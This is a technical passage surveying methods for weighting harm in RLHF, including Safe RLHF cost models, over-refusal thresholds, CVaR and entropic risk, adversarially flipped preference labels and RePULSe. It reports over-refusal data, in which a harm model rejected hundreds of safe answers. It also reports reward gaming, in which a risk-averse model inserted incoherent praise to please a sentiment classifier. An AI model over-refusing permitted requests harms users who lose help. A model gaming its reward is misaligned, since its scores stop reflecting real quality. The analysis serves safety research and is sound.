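Grades and estimates both fail worst when nobody recognises a critical case, because the case then receives an ordinary weight. In the test set with 9,990 routine and 10 critical comparisons, suppose annotators give eight of the critical ones a cost of 10,000 each but mistake the other two for routine ones. If those two are the critical comparisons that Model B misranks, its estimated harm is 100, against 500 for Model A. Model B would then be chosen, even though its true harm is 20,098.

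Weighting also reduces the influence of the two unrecognised comparisons on training. Each carries one 10,000th of the total weight in an unweighted loss, but only about one 90,000th in the weighted loss, because the eight recognised comparisons make up most of the total.

### Sensitivity and over-refusal

Estimates of the cost of a miss can differ a hundredfold, even for a danger that everyone recognises. If a false alarm costs 1 and a miss costs 100, then under the threshold rule for two kinds of error, a system should refuse a request once the probability of harm reaches 1/101. If a miss costs 10,000, the threshold falls to 1/10,001. The two estimates lead to opposite decisions on every request with a probability of harm between about 0.01% and 1%.

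If developers assume the highest plausible cost, the result is over-refusal, in which the model rejects harmless requests. This can also do harm, since a person who asks which painkillers are safe to combine and gets no answer may guess.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) measured how far a harm model can err towards labelling harmful answers safe. It compared its own harm model with an older one from *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023). Both models classified the same 1,000 answers, and human experts then checked the answers that each model had labelled safe.

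| Harm model | Answers passed | Safe according to experts | Unsafe according to experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 94 | 86 | 8 |
| New model | 786 | 714 | 72 |

The older model rejected at least 628 answers that the experts considered safe. XSTest is a set of 450 prompts that mixes harmful requests with harmless ones containing alarming words. Human reviewers counted 221 correct non-refusals among one system's answers to these prompts, while the new model counted 225 and the older one 18.

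Pandit and colleagues conclude that their model is better, but this depends on how much more harmful a miss is than a false alarm. In the test with 1,000 answers, the new model produces 628 fewer false alarms and 64 more misses, so it does less harm only if a miss is less than about ten times as harmful as a false alarm. If a miss is 100 times as harmful, rejecting all 1,000 answers would do less harm than using either model at the cutoffs tested. The test data included many attempts to trick a system into giving harmful answers, and about one in eleven of the answers that the models passed was unsafe. With ordinary requests, where unsafe answers are much rarer, the new, less cautious model could easily do less harm.

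Too much caution during training also makes a policy less useful. When Pandit and colleagues used a high fixed penalty for harm, all the policy's answers fell on the safe side of the cutoff, but many became much less helpful. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) reports a similar effect in simulated robots that had to press buttons without hitting obstacles. One method apparently overestimated the costs of collisions. Its robot incurred a cost of 4, well below the limit of 40, but its return was −2.0, compared with 9.0 for a robot trained on the true costs.

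### Minimax regret

A developer who can give only a range of costs can choose the decision whose regret would be smallest in the worst case. Regret here is the expected cost of a decision minus the expected cost of the best decision for someone who knew the true cost of a miss. Suppose that cost lies between L and H, and that a request is harmful with probability q. Refusing is most regrettable if the cost is L, and answering is most regrettable if it is H:

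largest regret from refusing = (1 − q) − qL

largest regret from answering = qH − (1 − q).

Refusing has the smaller of the two when

q ≥ 1 / (1 + (L + H)/2).

For costs between 100 and 10,000, the threshold is 1/5,051, the same as if a miss were known to cost 5,050, the midpoint. The upper end of the range largely determines the result. Raising it to 20,000 lowers the threshold to 1/10,051, and with no upper limit the rule refuses every request that carries any risk.

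This rule treats each request separately, as if the true cost of a miss could be low for one and high for another. If that cost is the same for all requests, a developer can instead choose the single threshold that minimises the largest total regret. When the risks of individual requests fall evenly between 0 and 1%, that threshold is approximately 1/√(LH), or one in 1,000. In this example, a threshold that is too cautious is much safer than one that is too lenient. A threshold of one in 10,000 would raise the largest total regret by only about a fifth, while one in 100 would make it more than 100 times as high.

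The best choice is often an action whose cost doesn't depend on the unknown ratio. Suppose a request has a 0.1% risk of harm, and sending it to a human reviewer, who always decides correctly, costs 0.2.

| Decision | Expected cost if a miss costs 100 | Expected cost if a miss costs 10,000 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 0.1 | 10 | 9.8 |
| Refuse | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Send to the reviewer | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

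All these calculations assume that q, the probability of harm, is known. Underestimating q tenfold has nearly the same effect as underestimating the cost of a miss tenfold, so using a range of costs helps little unless the harm model is calibrated. A range of costs also doesn't help with a danger that nobody has recognised, because the estimate of q will be close to zero.

### Learning harm separately

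Developers can train one model of helpfulness and another of harm, then limit the harm, without stating how much harm a gain in helpfulness is worth. Safe RLHF was the first widely used version of this idea for language models. Annotators first marked each answer as safe or unsafe, counting it as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. They then ranked pairs of answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer may win on helpfulness while a refusal wins on harmlessness.

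The helpfulness rankings train an ordinary reward model. The harmlessness rankings and the safety labels train a cost model C, whose loss for each pair is

−ln σ(C₁ − C₂) − ln σ(s₁C₁) − ln σ(s₂C₂).

Answer 1 is the more harmful of the two, and s is +1 for an answer marked unsafe and −1 for one marked safe. The first term is the Bradley-Terry loss with "more harmful" in place of "preferred". The other two terms push the scores of unsafe answers above zero and those of safe answers below it.

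Dai and colleagues wanted every answer to have a cost of at most zero. Reinforcement learning can't easily enforce this for every possible answer, so they limited the average instead:

maximise E[reward] subject to E[C] + d ≤ 0,

where d makes the limit stricter or looser. Training then maximises

E[reward] − λ(E[C] + d),

and adjusts λ, the Lagrange multiplier, as it goes. *Safe RLHF-V* gives the update as

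ln λ_new = ln λ + α · λ · (E[C] + d),

where α is a step size and a moving average of recent costs stands in for E[C]. With λ = 1 and α = 0.1, an average 2 points above the limit raises λ to 1.22, and an average 2 points below it lowers λ to 0.82.

The multiplier λ determines how much extra reward is needed to offset each extra unit of cost. At λ = 2, an answer with one more unit of cost is favored only if it earns more than two extra units of reward. A developer who sets a limit on cost therefore still sets a rate for trading harm against reward, but learns that rate only during training.

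A small language model's share of harmful answers fell from 53.08% to 2.45% over three rounds of this training, which included new attempts to provoke harmful answers from the second round on. Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed exchange rates between helpfulness and harmlessness, ranging from 0.01 to 100. The extreme rates sacrificed one for the other, and even the moderate rates did worse than the adjustable multiplier in GPT-4's evaluations. In theory, some fixed rate should do about as well, so the multiplier's main advantage is probably that it finds a suitable rate without a search.

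Asking about helpfulness and safety separately made annotators slightly more consistent. They agreed on 69.00% of helpfulness judgements and 66.53% of safety judgements, compared with 61.65% when they gave a single overall preference. However, they still disagreed on about a third of safety judgements, so the safety limit is based on noisy data.

The cost model also has the same weakness as the Bradley-Terry loss, because its label terms reflect how many annotators call an answer unsafe, not how much harm it would do. If equally many annotators mark an insult and a recipe for poison as unsafe, these terms give both the same cost. The rankings could separate the two, but only if both answered the same prompt.

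Li and colleagues tested whether robots that satisfy a learned cost limit also satisfy the true one. In their tasks, one collision tends to lead to others, so a few attempts accumulate very high costs. A Safe RLHF-style cost model predicted a roughly symmetric distribution of costs and underestimated the average. In five of six tasks, robots that stayed within the learned limit exceeded the true one. In the button task, their true cost was 50.78 against a limit of 40.

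Li and colleagues correct this by adding a margin δ to the loss for unsafe behaviour, which becomes −ln σ(C − δ). With δ = 1, the robots stayed within the true limit in all six tasks. With δ = 2, the robots were too cautious in the tasks where the researchers tried it. Li and colleagues also prove that the margin gives the learned costs a "heavier" tail, meaning only that more of the costs exceed any given positive level. Raising every unsafe cost by the same amount would have the same effect without distinguishing a scrape from a crash.

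### The dispute over ranking harm

Pandit and colleagues attribute the older model's false alarms to the rankings. When both answers in a pair are safe, the ranking term still raises the cost of the less safe one, and they argue that this can push that cost above zero. Their two supporting calculations do not hold for Safe RLHF's actual loss.

One calculation in the paper uses a model that gives a safe answer a cost of −0.916 and an unsafe answer a cost of 2.609. The paper reports a loss of 11.736 for the ranking term and 12.212 with the label terms included, and takes these high values as a sign that training would make a good model worse. But the stated costs give losses of only 3.55 and 3.96, even when the safe answer is treated as the more harmful one, as it is in the paper's formula. With the answers in Safe RLHF's order, the losses fall to 0.03 and 0.44, because the model scores both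 answers correctly.

The other calculation concerns two safe answers, the safer of which has a fixed cost of −0.9. With five answers there are ten comparisons, and Pandit and colleagues count the ranking term ten times but the safety label only five times. The best cost for the less safe answer is then about 0.1, on the unsafe side. But Safe RLHF's loss includes the safety labels in every comparison. With equal numbers of ranking and label terms, the best cost solves

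σ(C) = σ(−0.9 − C),

which gives C = −0.45, on the safe side.

The false alarms are real even if this explanation is wrong. Pandit and colleagues also suggest that the older model reacts to alarming words, which fits the XSTest result. They trained their own model only on safe and unsafe labels, using 2,500 examples that include harmless answers with such words. This probably helped it on their test data, but XSTest was not part of its training.

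Their second proposal replaces the adjustable multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only when the average cost exceeds the limit d:

E[reward] − λ · max(E[C] − d, 0).

The paper proves that the best policy under this objective exceeds the limit by at most ε if λ ≥ R/ε, where R is the largest possible reward magnitude. The proof assumes that some policy within the limit earns an average reward of at least zero. If rewards can be as low as −R, the condition becomes λ ≥ 2R/ε. With rewards between −10 and 10, keeping the excess below 0.01 would require λ = 2,000. A penalty of 30, the high setting in the paper's experiments, would guarantee only an excess below 0.67 on a cost scale from 0 to 1. In practice, the paper uses a moderate λ chosen by trial, so the theorem guarantees little about the trained policy.

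Human judges scored that policy above Safe RLHF's, with win rates of 59% for harmlessness and 54% for helpfulness. Because Pandit and colleagues changed both the cost model and the penalty, the comparison doesn't show which change helped.

### Severity orders and majority preferences

Some recent methods let developers adjust how harm is handled after training. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost as the model generates an answer. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues, 2026) trains a reward model that takes a written safety policy as input along with each answer, so a developer can change the policy without retraining.

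To teach their model about severity, Jiang and colleagues have a language model divide a category such as violence into narrower types and put these in order of severity. Another prompt produces guidelines of increasing strictness, which forbid only the worst type, then the two worst, and so on. Because the resulting guidelines don't always follow the intended order, the researchers test each pair on real conversations. They keep a pair only if they are 95% confident that the stricter guideline catches more than 95% of what the more lenient one catches. With no exceptions, this takes at least 59 conversations. The reward model then learns to score the same answer lower under the stricter guideline, by a set margin. (The printed formula has the two guidelines the wrong way round.)

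In a manual check of 100 pairs, 85 matched the intended order. The trained model reached F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, of 94.6% and 75.8% on two tests with changing safety policies. The procedure needs no new human labels, but it learns an order only within each category, so it can't measure how much worse one type is than the next or compare a violent answer with a leak of private data. It looks for missing types only in conversations already labeled unsafe, so it won't uncover a danger that the original labels missed.

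Preferences from many people can also contain a shared safety signal that nobody has labelled. Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, assume that users have different goals but all subtract a large penalty K for each unsafe step. If sequences have L steps and K exceeds 2L times the largest reward a user assigns to a single step, every user prefers every safe sequence to every unsafe one. A reward model trained on unlimited data then learns the same ranking. With 50 steps and rewards between −1 and 1, K must exceed 100.

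The learned reward also contains the majority's other preferences. Lin and Brown prove that if one group supplies a large enough share of the data, the learned ranking matches that group's ranking exactly. The required share is between half and nearly all of the data, depending on how the group ranks the options. In an experiment where the majority supplied ten times as much data as the minority, the reward model still scored safe behaviour above unsafe behaviour, but it gave too much reward to whatever suited the majority's goal. Adding this reward to a new task's reward worked well only with a carefully chosen weight. Lin and Brown therefore learn separate skills from the crowd's preferences and train a second policy to combine them.

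Their result depends on everyone recognising the danger. If most judges prefer an answer that recommends taking two drugs together because they don't know the interaction is fatal, the reward model learns to prefer that answer too.

### What a limit on average harm permits

A limit on expected cost, like a limit on average error, constrains only an average. It treats a small harm every time and a rare disaster as equivalent if their average costs are the same.

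| Harm | Average harm | Share of outputs with harm above 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 every time | 1 | 0 |
| 1,000 once in 1,000 outputs | 1 | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 once in 1,000,000 outputs | 1 | 0.0001% |

Safe RLHF's costs can also be negative, so very safe answers offset unsafe ones in the average. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this safety compensation. For example, two answers with costs of −10 and 5 average −2.5, which satisfies a limit of zero even though the second answer is unsafe. When Peng and colleagues applied Safe RLHF to a small Llama model, the average cost fell to −6.92, but the cost model still classed 23% of the answers as unsafe.

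Peng and colleagues instead penalise max(C, 0) for each answer, so a negative cost no longer offsets a positive one. This reduced the unsafe share of answers to 9%, with slightly higher helpfulness scores than before the safety training. GPT-4 was a stricter judge, rating 69% of the answers safe, compared with 46% for Safe RLHF. The new penalty still averages harm across answers, so it is the same for all three rows of the table. A penalty that keeps growing until no answer has a positive cost would in theory rule out all three, but Peng and colleagues cap it to keep training manageable, which again limits how heavily harm can be penalised.

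A developer can limit the probability of serious harm instead. If the limit allows at most 0.01% of outputs to cause harm above 10, the system in the second row of the table fails. The system in the third row passes, because this kind of limit ignores how far the harm exceeds 10.

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, consider the whole distribution of costs. Ideally, for every level of cost, a new policy should exceed that level no more often than a reference policy does. A new policy that causes harm of 1,000 once in 1,000 outputs would fail this test if the reference policy always causes harm of 1.

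The condition that Chittepu and colleagues enforce in training is weaker than what their guarantee requires. It adds up the improvements at each quantile of the cost distribution, ignores any quantile that got worse, and requires a total of at least 10. If the reference policy always has a cost of 11, a new policy with a cost of 0 in 99.9% of cases and 1 million in the rest passes, because its total improvement is 10.99. They state that their guarantee also requires the amounts by which quantiles got worse to shrink to zero, which they expect to happen towards the end of training.

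In the experiments, a cost model classed 93% of Safe RLHF's answers as safe. The new method reached 92% with equal weight on all quantiles, 97% with a weighting based on CVaR (the average over the worst cases), and 88% when it controlled a single quantile. The first and last of these figures varied considerably between training runs.

Statistical confidence addresses another weakness, which is that developers know the average cost only from a sample. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, set aside some prompts for a final test and release the trained policy only if

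(sample mean) + t · (sample standard deviation) / √m ≤ limit,

where m is the number of test answers and t depends on the confidence required. If the policy fails, the procedure returns "No Solution Found", and the developer can keep the old model. No unsafe policy passed in 30 trials with a permitted failure rate of 10%. By itself, that result is compatible with a true rate of up to 9.5%, at 95% confidence.

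The test assumes that the sample mean follows a normal distribution, and rare disasters break this assumption. Suppose a policy has a cost of −0.5 on every answer except one in 10,000, which costs 10,000. Its true average is about 0.5, above a limit of zero. A test with 4,000 answers has a 67% chance of including no disaster, in which case the sample mean is −0.5 with no variation and the policy passes. The procedure would therefore release this unsafe policy two times out of three, although it is supposed to do so at most one time in ten. Chittepu and colleagues note that one can replace the normal approximation with a bound that holds for any distribution of costs within a known range. For this policy, with a range of about 10,000 and the same 4,000 answers, the bound would add roughly 170 to the sample mean, so even a policy that never caused a disaster would fail.

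## Does it help to optimise the worst cases instead of the average?

Investors also have to guard against rare large losses that an average hides, and developers can replace the average with one of several risk measures from mathematical finance.

### Measures of risk

Let L be the loss in a random case, with larger values worse, and let α be a small fraction such as 1%. The value at risk (VaR) is the loss at the edge of the worst fraction α, so at most a share α of cases are worse than it. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss within that worst fraction. The entropic risk is

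(1/λ) · ln E[e^(λL)],

which is close to the average when λ is small and approaches the largest possible loss as λ grows. The strictest measure is the maximum loss, which depends only on the single worst case.

The three patterns of harm at the end of the previous section all average 1, but they score very differently on these measures.

| Harm | VaR at 1% | CVaR at 1% | Entropic risk, λ = 0.01 | Maximum |
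|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 every time | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1,000 once in 1,000 outputs | 0 | 100 | 314 | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 once in 1,000,000 outputs | 0 | 100 | 998,618 | 1,000,000 |

The value at risk doesn't reflect either kind of disaster because both are rarer than 1%. CVaR reflects them but is the same for both, since they contribute the same total harm to the worst 1% of cases. It would differ between them only if α were below 0.1%. Entropic risk differs sharply between them, but it depends on the unit of harm. Doubling every harm in the second row more than quadruples its entropic risk, from 314 to 1,309.

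By its definition, CVaR seems to require ranking all cases first. Rockafellar and Uryasev found a formula that avoids this:

CVaR(L) = min over t of { t + (1/α) · E[max(L − t, 0)] }.

The best t is the value at risk. In the second row of the table it is 0, and the formula gives 0 + 100 × 1 = 100. The formula is useful in training because gradient descent can adjust t along with the model. Its derivative with respect to t is 1 − P(L > t)/α, so t settles where a share α of cases has a loss above t.

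A second formula, called the dual, shows what CVaR does to individual cases:

CVaR(L) = max over q of E[q · L], where 0 ≤ q ≤ 1/α and E[q] = 1.

Here q gives each case a weight. The weights average 1, none exceeds 1/α, and CVaR is the largest weighted average loss they allow. At α = 1%, the worst 1% of cases get a weight of 100 and all others get 0. Minimising CVaR therefore resembles training with cost weights, except that the weights depend on the losses and change as the model learns.

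The dual also makes CVaR a form of distributionally robust optimisation, which trains a model to do well on the worst distribution in a set. For CVaR, the set contains every distribution in which no example is more than 1/α times as common as in the training data. Entropic risk has a similar dual, which penalises KL divergence from the training distribution instead of capping the weights.

### What is in the tail?

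Whether optimising the worst cases reduces harm depends on what L measures. In the test set for Models A and B, the worst 1% is 100 of the 10,000 comparisons. Model A makes 500 errors and Model B makes 100. If every error counts as 1, the worst 1% consists entirely of errors for both models, so both have a CVaR of 1.0. At α = 5%, CVaR is 1.0 for Model A and 0.2 for Model B, which favours Model B, the more dangerous model. Using the Bradley-Terry loss instead doesn't help, because both models score every pair 2 points apart, so every error has a loss of 2.13.

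With costs included, CVaR at 1% is 1.0 for Model A and 201 for Model B. But the average cost, 0.05 for Model A and 2.01 for Model B, already ranks the models correctly. The correct ranking depends on including the costs, and a tail measure can't replace that information.

Once the harm from each error is known, CVaR adds an extra penalty for concentrated harm. Misranking all 9,990 routine comparisons does 9,990 units of harm, and misranking a single critical one does 10,000. The average harm per comparison is about 1.0 either way, but CVaR at 1% is 1.0 in the first case and 100 in the second. A developer might want this penalty if one large harm is worse than many small ones with the same total, for example because it is irreversible.

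If the stated costs already reflect the extra seriousness of severe errors, CVaR counts it twice. Under CVaR at 1%, a policy that does 50 units of harm in every output scores better than one that does 1,000 units in one of every 1,000 outputs, although the first policy does 50 times as much harm overall.

*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes between kinds of tail risk: risk over prompts, responses, groups such as annotators or categories of harm, and the opponents that a policy's responses compete with. Reducing the wrong kind of risk can leave a danger unaddressed.

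*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) computes CVaR separately for each prompt, over the policy's possible responses, and then averages over prompts. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 always leads to 1,000 units of harm and the others never lead to any. CVaR at 1% is 1,000 for that prompt and 0 for the rest, so the average over prompts is 1, the same as the plain average harm. If instead every prompt leads to that harm once in 1,000 responses, the result is 100. Pooling the responses to all prompts before taking the worst 1% gives 100 in both cases. Computing CVaR prompt by prompt therefore gives extra weight to rare bad responses to a prompt, but not to a rare prompt that the policy always gets wrong.

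Liu and colleagues use the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula with a small network that predicts the threshold t for each prompt. Their policy also takes α as an input, so users can choose how cautious it should be without retraining. They report that, with language models of up to eight billion parameters, one policy performs about as well as separate policies trained for each risk level.

Risk over groups protects against a change in the mix of cases. Horwitz and colleagues give the example of training data that is 60% safe, 20% mildly unsafe, 15% moderately unsafe and 5% severely unsafe, while the proportions in use turn out to be 30%, 30%, 20% and 20%. CVaR over groups at α = 25% prepares for this, because it allows any group to become four times as common. The entropic version maximises

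−(1/λ) · ln Σ pₑ e^(−λZₑ),

where pₑ is the share of group e in the data and Zₑ is the policy's average success on it. During training, each group's weight is proportional to pₑ e^(−λZₑ). With λ = 5 and success rates of 80%, 70%, 60% and 30% on the four groups, the weight of the severely unsafe group rises from 5% to 31%.

The method gives extra weight to whichever group the policy handles worst. If that were the safe group, perhaps because its limericks are hard, training would concentrate on limericks. The method also needs a group label for every case, so it offers no protection against a danger that nobody has labelled.

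### Risk-averse fine-tuning

The simplest way to train a policy on its worst outputs is to discard the good ones. Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025) did this in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* with two older language models, GPT-2 and the larger GPT-J. One task was to finish a film review positively, even if it began as a complaint. The other two were to continue a possibly hostile text without toxicity. Existing sentiment and toxicity classifiers supplied the rewards.

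Training at first uses every answer the policy gives to a batch of prompts. After a set number of updates, the share it uses shrinks steadily until only the fraction α with the lowest rewards remains. The gradual change matters because a policy that trains only on failures from the start has few successes to learn from.

The table gives average scores on the most negative or toxic prompts. Higher is better.

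| Task and model | Ordinary RLHF | Risk-averse training |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, GPT-2 | −1.16 | −0.44 |
| Film reviews, GPT-J | −1.51 | −1.11 |
| Jigsaw comments, GPT-2 | 1.69 | 2.06 |
| RealToxicityPrompts, GPT-2 | 2.56 | 2.83 |

The toxicity results are fairly clear, as the differences are several times the variation between three training runs. The film-review results are less certain because the GPT-2 scores varied by 0.4 to 0.5 between runs and there was only one run with GPT-J. Risk-averse training also made the models slightly worse at predicting positive reviews written by people. GPT-2's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 44.3 to 47.4.

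As α fell from 0.4 to 0.2, making training more cautious, the average reward over 5,000 film-review prompts rose from 1.57 to 1.76. Perplexity also rose, from 46.3 to 48.6. A plausible explanation for the higher reward is that the policy had little left to learn from high-reward outputs, so dropping them focused training on where it could still improve.

The "tail" in this evaluation is a set of difficult prompts, and the scores are averages over them. The scores show that the policy performs better on hostile prompts, but not how bad its worst outputs are. Also, with α between 0.2 and 0.4, no output can get more than five times its normal weight, so an error that occurs once in 1,000 outputs would get at most 0.5% of the total weight.

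### Preference games

Horwitz and colleagues apply risk aversion to a form of training that has no reward model. In a preference game, the value of a response is the probability that a judge prefers it to an opponent's response. During training, the opponent is a copy of the policy. The usual method averages this probability over the opponent's responses, but Horwitz and colleagues use CVaR or entropic risk instead.

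Suppose one response always beats half of the opponent's responses and always loses to the other half, while another has even odds against all of them. Both win half the time on average. Against the quarter of opposing responses that are hardest to beat, the first never wins and the second still wins half the time, so risk-averse training favours the second. But what makes those responses hard to beat may have nothing to do with harm. If the judge prefers a detailed recipe for poison to everything the opponent writes, the recipe wins even in its worst cases.

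The experiments used the two-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 and the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, whose labels cover helpfulness, safety and three levels of severity. During training, the judge was a classifier that had learned from preferences and safety labels. In the final tests, a response won only if the judge preferred it and a separate cost model rated it safer.

Each policy competed against eight opponents: the base model, the same model at four other temperatures (settings for how random its output is), and three other chat models. The four prompt sets contained 100 random prompts, 100 on which the helpfulness and safety labels conflicted, 100 with the most severe violations, and 136 with the mildest. The table gives win rates on the worst 12.5% of prompts in each set.

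| Training objective | Random | Conflict | Most severe | Mildest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 27.1% | 33.8% | 57.2% | 50.8% |
| Entropic, weaker (τ = 5) | 30.8% | 37.1% | 54.8% | 48.8% |
| Entropic, stronger (τ = 10) | 37.1% | 40.3% | 60.9% | 53.6% |
| CVaR, worst 25% | 36.8% | 37.2% | 56.5% | 49.4% |
| CVaR, worst 12.5% | 30.8% | 34.2% | 56.8% | 48.6% |

Only the stronger entropic objective beat the average objective on all four sets. Both CVaR objectives beat it on the random and conflicting prompts but did slightly worse on the two sets chosen for unsafe content. The results are imprecise because the worst 12.5% of 100 prompts is only about 12 prompts. On random prompts, the reported margin of error is 12.3 points for the average objective and 9.5 points for the stronger entropic one.

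Horwitz and colleagues say that risk aversion brings robustness "without a performance tax", meaning no loss of average performance. Their tables of tail results don't list average win rates, but they do give the ratio of the worst-quarter win rate to the average, and how much each objective improved the worst quarter. Since no win rate can exceed 100%, these figures imply that the stronger entropic policy also had a higher average than the baseline on all four sets.

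However, the baseline compared each response with only one opposing response, whereas the risk-averse policies used eight, according to the appendix. Some or all of the improvement may come from the additional comparisons. Policies that also used eight but optimised the average are a fairer baseline, but the paper's results for them are inconsistent. In the main text, the risk-averse policies matched or beat such a policy against every opponent on random prompts, with safety win rates 1 to 3 points higher. In the appendix, a group-weighted policy and the policies that optimised the average with eight responses had the highest average safety and combined win rates on random prompts. Any loss of average performance is probably small, but the evidence doesn't rule one out.

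The same experiment tested two group-based methods. They came a few points behind the best risk-averse policies, but did better than policies trained on the average on the severity sets. The first method was named after group distributionally robust optimisation but used fixed weights of 1, 2, 4 and 8 for the four severity levels, so it tested modest weighting by severity. Only the second, which applied CVaR across groups, adapted its weights to the worst results.

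### Mislabelled and ambiguous pairs

If the worst cases are defined as the training pairs with the highest loss, they tend to be mislabelled pairs. Suppose a reward model ranks every pair correctly by the same gap, but 5% of the labels are wrong. The mislabelled pairs then have the highest losses, so they make up all of the worst 1%. CVaR training on that 1% would give the pairs in it 100 times their normal weight and give no weight to correctly labelled pairs.

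Optimising the worst cases can stop the model from learning a preference at all. Suppose 5% of labels go against the majority and the model can't tell which ones, so it gives every pair the same gap. Minimising the average loss gives a gap of ln 19, or 2.94. Minimising CVaR at 10%, or at any lower level, gives a gap of zero, so the trained model would give a safe recipe and a poisonous one the same score. This happens because the minority labels have the largest losses whenever the gap is positive, and they make up at least half of the tail, so shrinking the gap always reduces CVaR. At 20%, the best gap is still only ln 3, or 1.10.

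Horwitz and colleagues avoid this problem in theory by comparing the model with known preference probabilities, which it can match exactly. Risk aversion over prompts or response pairs then leaves the best policy unchanged and affects only how training reaches it. Reward models are usually trained on one label per pair rather than known probabilities, so they lack this protection.

Ambiguity causes a similar problem when training targets the worst group. Even a perfect model has an average Bradley-Terry loss of 0.67 on a group where judges split 60 to 40 on every pair, compared with 0.06 where they split 99 to 1. Training would therefore keep concentrating on the ambiguous group however well the model already fits it. Subtracting each group's lowest achievable loss would prevent this, but estimating that loss requires several labels for each pair.

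Deliberately false labels are worse still. Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, analyse a learner that chooses a policy in each of K episodes and then receives one comparison between what happened and a fixed reference. An adversary can flip up to C of the labels. Regret is the difference between the best achievable CVaR of reward and the CVaR of the chosen policies, added up over all episodes. Apart from logarithms, lower-order terms and factors that don't involve K, C or α, their algorithm keeps it within

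√(K/α) + C/α.

The first term is the error from learning from noisy but uncorrupted labels, and the second is the loss from corruption. Moving from the average (α = 1) to the worst 1% (α = 1%) multiplies the first by 10 and the second by 100. In the dual formula, the weights q average 1, which limits ordinary estimation errors, but an adversary can concentrate the damage on cases where q reaches 1/α. In a million episodes, corruption becomes the larger term after about 1,000 flipped labels at α = 1 and after about 100 at α = 1%. These are upper bounds, so actual losses may be smaller.

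Ni and Lai reduce the damage from false labels by giving less weight to comparisons in directions where the reward estimate is uncertain, since a false label has the most influence there. The algorithm sets each weight before receiving the label. They tested it on a small synthetic problem with nine possible policies, 6,000 episodes, 20 flipped labels and α = 20%. With a known model of how actions led to outcomes, average regret was between 2,603 and 2,700 under four kinds of attack, compared with 5,367 to 5,505 for a version that allowed for corruption but weighted all comparisons equally. A method that ignored corruption sometimes had lower regret than either, but its uncertainty estimates became invalid as the number of flips grew.

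This remedy also tends to reduce the weight of rare critical cases, because their estimates are likely to be uncertain too. A learner that can request more comparisons of these cases will become more certain about them and restore their weight, but with a fixed dataset they would lose influence. A developer could instead ask experts to recheck the pairs with the highest losses before training on them, which is affordable because there are few such pairs.

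### Too few samples in the tail

At α = 1%, CVaR training uses only one of every 100 outputs the policy produces. Ni and Lai's first term implies a similar increase in comparisons, because keeping the average regret per episode the same takes 100 times as many episodes as at α = 1. Using so little of the data may be why, in the preference games, training on the worst 12.5% (one of eight opposing responses) helped less with random and conflicting prompts than training on the worst 25%.

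Estimates of risk from small samples can also be far too low. In the second row of the table of risk measures, the entropic risk is 314, but the average estimate from batches of 64 outputs is only about 36, because 94% of batches contain no disaster and give an estimate of 0. Horwitz and colleagues keep a running estimate of this bias and correct for it. This works well in their simulations, where payoffs lie between 0 and 1, but in this example the correction would add only about 3.

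Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, point out that the problem grows as training succeeds, because bad outputs get less correction as they become rarer. Their solution, RePULSe, trains a second language model to produce low-scoring outputs, each with a probability proportional to

(its probability under the policy) × e^(−b × score).

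Suppose a bad output has a one-in-a-million probability and scores 10 points below everything else. Under this target, its probability rises to about 2% for b = 1 and over 99% for b = 2. Training then makes the policy less likely to produce such outputs, while a standard reward objective preserves the policy's general performance.

In a small demonstration, the policy could add at most two tokens to "This man is a", few enough to calculate the exact probability of a swear word. Standard methods reduced this probability quickly, but it then levelled off. RePULSe reduced it much further, with nearly the same average reward.

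Zhao and colleagues then trained language models with 135 million and one billion parameters on 20,000 ordinary and adversarial prompts. RePULSe gave a better trade-off between average performance and the frequency of very low scores, most clearly when such scores were already rare. It did so with half as many policy updates, because the other half of the samples went to the second model. It also appeared to resist automated attacks better, although that test had only ten prompts.

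The advantage depended on the policy being almost fully trained. When the penalty for drift was weaker and longer training still brought large improvements, standard methods with twice as many updates did far better. The second model also has to come across bad outputs before it can learn to produce them. If it starts as a copy of a policy that produces a certain bad output once in a million times, it may need about a million samples to find that output, unless it first learns to produce similar outputs that are more common. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a well-trained policy may give the second model little to learn from. They also warn that this model learns to be harmful, and that a capable one could do damage if someone stole it.

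### Harms that receive high scores

All the methods that look for low scores miss harmful outputs that the reward model rates highly. Under the RePULSe target with b = 1, an output that scores 10 points too high becomes about 22,000 times less likely to be found in the search. CVaR training leaves such an output out of the tail and may even make it more common, because producing outputs with reliably high scores helps avoid low ones.

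In the film-review experiment, the sentiment classifier rewarded positive words, and training on the worst scores made the policy better at supplying them. In one harmless example, the prompt calls a film awful and its plot stupid, and breaks off after "The acting". The risk-averse model continued "was fantastic and I loved", which makes little sense after the prompt but scored much better than the ordinary model's continuation.

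The main RePULSe experiments can't detect this kind of failure, because they define a bad output as one that the training reward model scores very low. Zhao and colleagues chose the cutoffs by reading outputs. They found that most outputs below the cutoffs were very bad, but accepted that some bad outputs would score above them. Horwitz and colleagues used a stronger test, measuring harm with a cost model that played no part in training. But their training judge was trained partly on labels from the same dataset family as the cost model's, so the two may share some errors.

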